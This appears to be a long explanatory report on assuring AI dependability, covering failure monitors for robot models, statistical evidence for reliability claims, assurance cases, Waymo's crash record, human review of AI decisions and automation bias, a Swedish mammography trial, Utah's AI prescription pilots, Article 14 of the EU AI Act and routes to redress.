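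The appearance monitor was more useful on images the researchers had deliberately damaged. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor rejected all of them. The internal monitor missed nearly all of these errors, perhaps because the noise disrupted the values it checks. But under the heaviest fog, the appearance monitor rejected 95% of images, although the network was right on 71%. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the appearance monitor caught only about 16% of those errors.

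A robot's monitor has to warn of a failure before it happens. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests such a monitor on models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The monitor is a small network that reads the larger model's internal values at each step. Its training data include each failed attempt only up to the failure, so that it learns the warning signs rather than the aftermath.

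They set the alarm threshold by joint calibration, which aims to limit false alarms and also guarantee that the monitor catches a minimum share of failures in time. If the calibration data don't support both targets, the method returns no threshold. The researchers compared it with max-conformal calibration, which limits only false alarms. They repeated the experiment 14 times in simulation with different tasks or data held back. These are the average results when at most 20% of successful attempts should trigger an alarm:

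| Calibration | Runs with a threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, unfamiliar tasks | Failures caught in time, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Max-conformal | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |

Joint calibration also required the monitor to catch at least 35% of failures in time. It found a threshold in seven of 14 runs. On familiar tasks, all seven met both targets. On unfamiliar tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, five of the seven met the false-alarm target and four met the detection target. With max-conformal calibration, only three of 14 runs met the false-alarm target on unfamiliar tasks. This comparison is somewhat biased toward joint calibration because it excludes the seven runs without a threshold. Joint calibration also raised fewer alarms,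 and on unfamiliar tasks 63% of failures happened without a timely warning.

Better calibration cannot fully solve this, because the monitor also got worse at telling failures from successes. Podolinsky and colleagues measured this ability by the average share of failures caught in time at false-alarm rates of up to 40%. Random alarms would score at most 20%. The monitor scored 67.8% on familiar tasks, but only 39.0% when the robot needed a skill missing from the training data, such as pushing a button. The strongest earlier method that also learned from the model's internal values scored 30.1% on these new skills.

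The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often the robot fails. In these simulations, about 58% of attempts failed. If the monitor catches 35% of failures and raises false alarms on 20% of successes, 71% of its alarms are correct. For a robot that fails on only 5% of attempts, the same two rates would make just 8% of alarms correct, and a factory that stopped the robot at every alarm would nearly always interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded.

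## How much evidence does a claim of dependability need?

The lower the claimed failure rate, the more evidence a claim of dependability needs. Suppose an insurer wants to show that its AI agent for small car claims pays the wrong amount in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. The simplest evidence would be a long run of test cases without a failure.

### Testing without a failure

If a system fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass 1,000 tests in a row 37% of the time, so a clean run of that length proves little. For 95% confidence, the run has to be so long that an agent at the limit would complete it at most 5% of the time:

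0.999<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, which gives 2,995 tests

If *p* is small, it takes about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per trial is below *p*. The same rule works for hours of operation, because a system with a constant failure rate of λ per hour runs for *t* hours without failing with probability e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. Claiming a rate below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

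A system is likely to pass only if it is much more dependable than the claim requires. An agent that fails once in 2,000 cases meets the requirement, but it would get through all 2,995 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. To allow for one failure, the insurer would have to plan for it in advance and run about 4,740 tests.

The tests also have to be a random sample of real cases, with a reliable way to tell whether each result is right. Three thousand variations on 30 customers' claims would not be 3,000 independent tests.

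### One failure in a billion hours

Makers of passenger aircraft have to keep catastrophic failures below about one per billion flight hours. In 1993, two papers argued that nobody can demonstrate this for software by testing. One of them, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that fails on one 10-hour flight in a billion. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

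Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that after a system has run for *t* hours without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. Stronger predictions require strong beliefs held before the test. To expect a million failure-free hours after testing for only 1,000, the observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

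Finding and fixing faults isn't enough to establish high dependability, because the faults that cause frequent failures turn up first and later repairs bring smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### Certificates that allow some errors

Many AI systems make too many errors for a test that allows none. Suppose the insurer claims only that at least 90% of its fraud model's flags are right. A run of 29 correct flags would be enough to support the claim, since 0.9<sup>29</sup> is just under 5%. But a model that is wrong on 5% of flags, well within the limit, would produce such a run only 23% of the time.

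The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, can be used even when the model has made some errors. It is the error rate at which the model would have exactly a 5% chance of making as few errors as it did, or fewer. The model gets its certificate if the bound is 10% or lower, so with 179 flags it can make at most 11 errors. A model with an error rate of 10% would make 11 or fewer errors 4.9% of the time, but 12 or fewer 8.4% of the time.

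Priye and colleagues calculated how many served examples a system needs for an 80% chance of getting this certificate. When there are several groups, such as different types of claim, each group needs its own certificate, and the chance that any certificate is false must stay below 5%.

| True error rate | Number of groups | Examples per group | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 179 | 179 |
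| 5% | 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 5% | 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 5% | 500 | 600 | 300,000 |
| 9% | 50 | 13,407 | 670,350 |

With 50 groups, each certificate can have only a 0.1% chance of being false, instead of 5%. Meeting this stricter limit requires fairly few extra examples per group, because the probability of a misleadingly good result falls roughly exponentially as the sample grows. The number of examples needed per group therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

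The margin between the true error rate and the limit matters much more. Random variation in a measured error rate shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting the margin from 5 percentage points to 1 takes about 25 times as many examples. The increase in the table is larger, at 30 times, partly because error counts vary more when the true error rate is 9% than when it is 5%.

Merging groups would require fewer examples, but a certificate for cars and tractors together could hide a failure on tractors. When Priye and colleagues kept unrelated types of request separate in one set of requests to a virtual assistant, the share of traffic they could certify fell by 17 to 25 percentage points. A higher target can also prevent certification. The researchers could certify a small agent's use of software tools at a target of 70% correct, but hardly any of it at 90%.

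### Why Bloomfield and Rushby want guards

Aircraft software gets approved for the strictest requirements because its makers don't rely on tests alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers first examine the design until they have good reason to believe it contains no relevant faults. If they are justifiably 95% sure, the software has at least a 95% chance of never failing through a design fault, even before testing. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that *n* hours without a failure then support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, instead of *n*.

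The first year's use might total 100,000 hours, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin. Each year of operation without a failure then supports operating for another year. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects this approach when it rests only on testing and experience, but accepts it when there are good prior grounds for confidence, although early users still bear more risk than later ones.

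Engineers lack those prior grounds for a learned component, whose weights don't reveal its faults. The developer's past successes are a weak substitute. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who knows only that a method has worked eight times out of eight should give it a 90% chance of working next time.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) concludes that black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail, give very low confidence in a system's dependability. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) therefore calls for guards or other external checks on AI components.

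A simple guard that blocks any payment above €500 without an employee's approval works whatever the agent's error rate. It limits the size of errors but doesn't prevent smaller ones, such as paying €300 when a different amount was due.

A second AI model could check the amounts, but its benefit is harder to establish. An agent that gets 1 payment in 1,000 wrong and a checker that misses 1 error in 100 would together let through 1 wrong payment in 100,000, but only if the checker catches the agent's errors as often as it catches errors in general. If the agent misreads a blurred invoice, the checker may well misread it too.

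Conventional software has the same problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The insurer therefore has to test the checker on the agent's actual mistakes.

### What Waymo's operating record can support

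These objections matter most for extremely rare failures. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves accept that operating experience and statistical tests, with some analysis to justify the assumptions, can support claims about less critical systems. A large fleet of self-driving vehicles also collects experience quickly, and showing that it has fewer crashes than human drivers takes far less evidence than showing a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

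Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, publishes such a comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The human benchmarks come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas, adjusted for where Waymo drives most. The comparison includes all crashes, regardless of who was at fault.

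| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |

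The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for errors in the benchmark. Even at the upper end of its interval, the rate of serious crashes is about 85% below the benchmark.

Some of the more detailed figures are much weaker. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. By the 3/*p* rule, zero such crashes over that distance rules out only rates above 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the local human benchmark of 0.22. The overall average also combines types of crash with very different results. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below.

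Deaths alone are too rare for a similar comparison. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so showing a lower rate would take about 300 million miles without a fatal accident. Waymo's cars have driven less than that, and at least one has been in a fatal crash. According to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and died after another car then hit them.

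Where Waymo does have enough miles, errors in the benchmark are a bigger concern than chance. Waymo assumes that police never hear of 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark would drop to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 56.7 million miles.

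The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* adds that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than human drivers', but its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher. The study supports Waymo's newer figures but does not verify them, because it covers less than a fifth of the 271 million miles behind them.

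Critics also dispute what Waymo should be compared with. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the gap in accidents may come mostly from automatic emergency braking. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi might still find the average useful, but it can't show that Waymo is safer than an attentive driver in a modern car.

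The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison excludes motorways, includes almost no snow and doesn't adjust for the time of day. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites, a problem that nobody could have detected from their record on city streets.

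Within those limits, Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average human driver on these streets, because a benchmark error would have to be very large to explain a 95% difference in serious crashes. The data do not similarly support a claim about deaths, let alone a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They also became available only after the cars had driven those miles. Waymo describes them as retrospective validation and says it uses a separate safety case to assess whether its system is ready for the road.

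### How an assurance case combines the evidence

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby build assurance cases from claims, evidence and arguments that connect the two. They add defeaters, which are specific doubts about any part of the case. Whoever writes the case has to refute each defeater or openly accept the remaining risk. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who want to approve a system tend to look for reasons it is safe.

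A small part of the insurer's case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 90% of version 3's fraud flags on private car claims are right. |
| Evidence | In a random sample of 179 flags from January to June, the insurer's files list 170 as confirmed fraud and 9 as errors. |
| Argument | With an error rate of 10%, 9 or fewer errors would occur only 1.3% of the time. The sample is random, the files are correct and future claims will be similar. |
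| Defeater | In 30 of the 170 confirmed cases, the customer withdrew the claim and nobody investigated it. |

Some of the 30 customers may have been honest people who gave up. If the insurer leaves their cases out, it has 9 errors in 149 flags. A model with an error rate of 10% would do at least this well 6.3% of the time, so the sample no longer supports the claim at 95% confidence. The insurer has to investigate the 30 cases or collect more flags.

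The arithmetic was correct, but the assumption about what the files recorded was wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish the measurement, here the entries in the files, from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it.

An assurance case can combine different kinds of evidence, such as test results, an analysis of the payment guard and records from operation, but several weak pieces of evidence do not necessarily make a strong case. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good development record combined with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

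### What an update does to the evidence

Because evidence can stop applying when a system changes, Pan and colleagues want developers to document every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever it affects. If a system learns from its own experience, they count each change it keeps as a new version.

An update that fixes a known fault can still make a system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to rule it out seems to be a long period of running without failures. In conventional software, engineers can separate the parts so that a change to one can't affect the others. Retraining a network can change all its weights, so it is hard to know which earlier test results still apply.

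The insurer can reuse some of its old evidence by comparing the two versions. Suppose it has shown that version 3 misclassifies at most 5% of claims. It runs versions 3 and 4 on the same 100,000 recent claims, without needing to know the right answers, and they disagree on 400, or 0.4%. Version 4 can be wrong only where version 3 was wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate on similar claims is at most about 5.4%. Investigators can concentrate on the 400 disagreements.

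This works much less well for strict claims. If version 3 had an error rate of at most 0.1%, version 4's could be as high as 0.5% under the same comparison, five times the earlier limit.

A large fleet can also collect new evidence, but it can do so quickly enough for only some claims. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If they all switched to a new version, they would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a rate below the human benchmark, which would take less than four weeks. To show the same for fatal crashes, they would need to drive about 300 million miles without one, which would take 18 months at the same pace. If Waymo updates its software more often than every 18 months, no version will drive far enough to support the claim about fatal crashes by itself, and Waymo would have to argue that the updates did not make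 such crashes more likely.

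## When should a case go to a person, and does that person catch the errors?

The insurer's fraud model can decide a claim alone or hand it to an employee. Reviews take time and employees make mistakes too, so handing over a claim is worthwhile only if the model is likely enough to be wrong.

### A handover rule from costs

Suppose a wrong decision costs the insurer 100, a review costs 5, and the reviewer gets 10% of cases wrong. If the model has a chance *p* of being wrong, letting it decide costs 100*p* on average. Handing the claim over costs 5 for the review plus 10% of 100 for the reviewer's errors, or 15 in total. The model should therefore act alone only when its chance of error is below 15%. With *L* for the cost of an error, *c* for the cost of a review and *r* for the reviewer's error rate, the rule is:

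act alone if *p* < *c*/*L* + *r*

If an error cost 20, the threshold would rise to 35%. If it cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to 10.5%. It would never fall below 10%, however much an error cost, because below that level the reviewer is wrong more often than the model.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose the model's confidence is 95% on each of 1,000 claims, but it is right on only 80% of them. The insurer lets the model decide because it expects to lose 5 per claim. It loses 20 per claim, or 20,000 in total, when reviewing every claim would have cost 15,000. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the model's confidence is 80% but it is right 95% of the time, the insurer pays 15 per claim for review when the model's errors would have cost an average of 5.

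Miscalibration changes the decision only if it moves the risk of error across the threshold. If the model gives 95% confidence and is right 88% of the time, it should still act alone, because the 12% risk of error is below the 15% threshold. The insurer will, however, lose more than it expects. A certificate that at most 10% of the decisions the model makes alone are wrong doesn't show that every claim is below the threshold, because that average can include claims with a risk far above 15%.

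### More referrals than reviewers can handle

Suppose 300 claims a day are above the threshold. The model has a 40% chance of error on each of 100 claims and a 20% chance on each of the other 200, but the reviewers have time for only 100 a day.

| What the insurer does with the 300 claims | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Hires enough reviewers for all of them | 4,500 |
| Reviews the 100 riskiest and lets the model decide the rest | 5,500 |
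| Reviews the first 100 to arrive and lets the model decide the rest | about 6,830 |
| Lets the model decide all of them | 8,000 |
| Reviews all of them in a third of the usual time, with 30% errors | 9,500 |

Rushed reviews are worse here than no reviews. If the insurer can't hire more reviewers, it should raise the threshold until referrals match the reviewers' capacity. That only requires ranking claims correctly by risk, so discrimination matters more than calibration. Letting the claims wait wouldn't work, because the backlog would grow by 200 claims a day and reach 40 days' work within 20 working days.

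A distribution shift can suddenly cause such an overload. In experiments by Priye and colleagues, a system that had adapted to a 5% concept shift handed over about half of all requests.

### Automation bias

The rule assumes that reviewers are wrong 10% of the time regardless of what the model recommends. In practice, people tend to accept a computer's answer even when they would have got the case right without it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

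In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), novices judged possible cancer cases alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Alone, they were right on 53% of 750 judgements, far below the AI's accuracy. Seeing its answers made them more accurate on every case it got right and less accurate on every case it got wrong. More than half of them had initially been right on two of the AI's three errors and could have corrected it, but many gave up their right answer. One of these errors was a case that the AI classified as cancer with 82% confidence, which 74% of the novices had initially judged correctly.

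Explanations can make people follow an AI's bad advice more often. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI more when a language model explained its predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. This result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found no significant effect of such explanations, helpful or harmful, when people predicted incomes and reoffending.

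*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured how often people recovered from an AI's errors on visual reasoning puzzles. People who saw the AI's probabilities got the right answer 37.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, and agreed with it 75.8% of the time when it was right. For those who saw explanations from a language model, the figures were 16.2% and 84.2%. The differences between the displays were not statistically significant, but recovery was low with all displays.

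The handover rule can take this into account. If reviewers correct a share *d* of the model's errors and spoil a share *f* of its right answers, a review is worthwhile only when:

*p* > (*c*/*L* + *f*)/(*d* + *f*)

A reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the model is right, has *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, so the threshold is again 15%. For the people who saw probabilities, *d* = 0.375 and *f* = 0.242, and the threshold is 47%. For those who saw explanations, it is 65%. The insurer would therefore lose money by sending either group a claim with a 30% chance of error.

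Trained claims handlers should do better than these participants, who solved only 24.6% of the puzzles without the AI, but expertise doesn't remove the problem. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that people working with an AI more accurate than they are, including radiologists and expert baggage screeners, often do worse than the AI alone. The insurer can measure *d* and *f* for its own staff by mixing settled claims into their reviews, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation.

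### Which warnings help reviewers

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested what information from an AI could help people notice its errors. They asked 272 American adults to judge from a few personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000. Each participant did 10 practice cases and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned the right answer after every case. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40.

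One group saw how often the AI had been right about similar people. To calculate this, the researchers trained a decision tree on the AI's mistakes, which sorted people into groups with different error rates. Other groups saw less or different information:

| Information shown | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer only | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
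| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Answer and AI's confidence | 82.5% |

Showing people the AI's overall accuracy did not significantly improve their decisions, presumably because the same 80% figure accompanied both good and bad advice. Accuracy on similar cases and plain confidence varied from case to case, and people who saw either one did significantly better than those without AI.

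The gains were small, however. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 80%. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so a fairer comparison is with the people who saw only the AI's answer. People who were also shown accuracy on similar cases scored 2.5 percentage points higher than that group, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

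The warnings also backfired when they were wrong. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that half came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, the odds of following wrong advice changed as follows:

| | AI's confidence | Accuracy on similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Suitably low figure | 39% lower | 45% lower |
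| Misleadingly high figure | 2.8 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

Overconfidence can therefore do harm even after a handover, by making the reviewer less likely to notice the error.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) retells this experiment for physicians and describes showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't fit that description well. In those cases, people were more likely to follow the wrong advice when shown this accuracy figure than when shown no figure, though perhaps less likely than when shown the AI's confidence. Also, the participants were members of the public guessing incomes, so the size of any benefit for doctors is unknown.

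### Vigilance and the design of the job

Reviewers can also miss errors because they have stopped looking carefully, and staying alert gets harder as the model becomes more reliable. If the model makes one error in 1,000 claims, a reviewer who checks 50 claims a day will come across an error about once every 20 working days.

Accidents are also evidence of this, though less conclusive than experiments. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes while the employee at the wheel only had to watch. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but misclassified her for most of that time, and warned the employee only 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee had been looking down for about six seconds. She was inattentive, but the job also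 required constant attention to a task that almost never needed her, and the warning left her no time to act.

Too much checking may also be a problem. Hallsworth's essay *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a survey of 1,488 workers that linked close oversight of AI to 12% more mental fatigue. The survey did not measure how many errors tired people miss. Hallsworth points out that overloaded reviewers need nearly the opposite remedy from bored ones, such as fewer systems to supervise rather than more practice at doing the work themselves.

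Chiodo and colleagues divide the failures of human review into five types, which the insurer might experience like this:

| Source of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| AI components | The model receives tractor claims, which nobody expected. |
| Process and workflow | The reviewer has forty seconds per claim or can't reverse a refusal. |
| Interface between person and machine | The screen shows only the word "fraud". |
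| Human component | The reviewer is tired, trusts the model too much or is afraid to contradict it. |
| Outside circumstances | The law or public opinion expects one reviewer to prevent every error. |

The types often occur together, and Chiodo and colleagues find all five in the Uber case. They argue that people often blame "human error" for failures caused by how the company combined the person with the machine. The employee, not Uber, bore the legal liability for the crash.

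They also distinguish three levels of human influence. In "trivial monitoring", the reviewer can only let the system continue or stop it, as in the Uber car. In an "endpoint action", the system prepares the case and the person makes the final decision. In an "involved interaction", the two exchange information repeatedly, for example when a handler asks the model to reconsider a claim using a new repair bill. More involvement gives the person more chances to catch a mistake but makes it harder to establish afterwards who caused one. The taxonomy doesn't show how often each failure occurs, because it rests on earlier literature and a few cases.

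In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a mistake in lawmaking that they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that an algorithm is bad at something people do well, such as handling unusual cases, so they add a person to the process and expect to get the strengths of both. But a combined system can have faults that neither the person nor the machine has alone. A handler who would investigate a claim carefully may approve it in seconds if a model has already cleared it, and the model's developers may tolerate more errors because they expect the handler to catch them.

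Rules also often fail to specify the person's role. Crootof and colleagues list roles that include correcting errors, justifying a decision, treating the people it affects with dignity, slowing the process down and taking responsibility. An employee who listens to a customer may preserve the customer's dignity without being able to judge the model's reasoning. Crootof and colleagues take no general position for or against human involvement, but want regulators to assess the person and the machine as one system, as they already do for railways and nuclear reactors.

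### A division of work that succeeded

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested a system that combined software with radiologists. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

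*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to standard double reading. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so AI did not increase the rate of false alarms. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, screening detected 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Interim results had shown 44% fewer readings with AI, according to ecancer (January 2026).

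The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial established that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

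By these figures, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but there were only slightly fewer interval cancers with AI, about 82 compared with 93. Some of the additional cancers may therefore be ones that would have appeared much later or never caused harm. However, fewer interval cancers in the AI group had unfavourable characteristics.

The arrangement avoided several of the problems above. A radiologist still read every scan, and the second reading went to the cases where it was most likely to matter. Radiologists also had fewer readings to do. But the trial compared complete arrangements, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the risk scores and how much from the help with finding suspicious areas.

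### Utah's staged prescriptions

Utah is trying out a system in which doctors gradually do less checking. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering prescriptions that an AI writes for adults with mild to moderate acne. The AI can choose from eight creams and gels, and refers patients to a physician if its confidence is too low. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes these stages:

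| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| Next 400 | Every prescription, weekly, after it has gone out |
| All later patients | A monthly check of at least 10% |

Reports differ on the details. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes daily reviews for the middle group and weekly samples after that. The company must also report harmful reactions within 24 hours and tell the state how often the AI and the physicians agree, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

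Acne cream is a sensible place to start. The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so most errors do little harm, which justifies fewer reviews under the handover rule. Early reviews also help measure the AI's error rate, a benefit the rule leaves out.

A hundred patients are too few to measure the error rate well. Even if physicians found no errors among them, the true rate could be almost 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the limit would be 0.6%. A serious reaction that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500. If these 500 patients were spread evenly over the eight medicines, there would be about 62 for each, and finding no errors among 62 would only rule out rates above 4.7% for that medicine.

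NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports that the AI agreed with doctors in over 96% of the company's internal tests, so some disagreements are likely. If physicians disagreed with 4 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. With 20 disagreements among 500, the range would narrow to about 2.5% to 6%. A fixed number of patients determines only how much evidence Utah will have. To decide whether to loosen the review, the state also needs a limit on the disagreement rate.

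Automation bias could make physicians' agreement with the AI look better than it should. A physician who sees the AI's choice before judging the case may accept a prescription they would not have written. The state would get better evidence if physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's answer.

The monthly checks are most useful for detecting large changes. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 were wrong, a random 10% sample would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If an update raised the number of errors to 50, the chance would be over 99%. Even then, patients might use the wrong medicine for weeks before anyone noticed.

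Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes an earlier Utah pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Counting each class separately keeps errors with a rarer drug from being missed among the renewals of a common one. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board objected to the pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. For the acne pilot, the company met the board before the launch, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

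### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, human oversight will become a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor how it works;
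- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Hallsworth's objection that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the necessary skills, attention or motivation is therefore only partly right. But neither Article 26 nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them a stop button without knowing how many errors they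 catch.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set these dates:

| High-risk systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The insurer's fraud model would probably not count as high-risk, because the insurance entry in Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. If the model wrongly flagged a customer's car claim, the customer would then have to rely on the insurer's own reviewers or an appeal.

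## How can people affected by a wrong decision get it corrected?

Suppose the insurer refuses the farmer's honest tractor claim because nobody reviewed the model's flag. Redress then takes six steps:

| Step | What the farmer needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To know that a model took part in the decision | The farmer assumes that an investigator found something. |
| Reasons | To know what counted against the claim | The farmer sends the invoice again, although the problem was a photograph. |
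| A way to contest | A contact, a fair deadline and help if necessary | The farmer gives up, and the refusal looks correct in the insurer's files. |
| A reviewer who can reverse the decision | Someone with authority, information and time | An employee runs the model again and gets the same answer. |
| A remedy | Payment, compensation for the delay and a corrected record | The farmer gets the money late and stays on a list of suspected fraudsters. |
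| Correction of similar cases | Nothing more for this claim, but other tractor owners need it | The insurer pays only those who appeal and keeps refusing the rest. |

Losses accumulate from step to step. If a fifth of the remaining customers are lost at each of the first five steps, only about a third of those wrongly refused (0.8⁵) receive a remedy.

In *Accountability Is A Design Property*, Cockburn (2026) argues that litigation is often out of reach for people harmed by AI decisions, who can rarely establish what happened. He suggests something like employment tribunals, which could demand documents, use independent technical experts, and order remedies beyond money, such as requiring an organisation to correct a system or stop using it.

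### Robodebt

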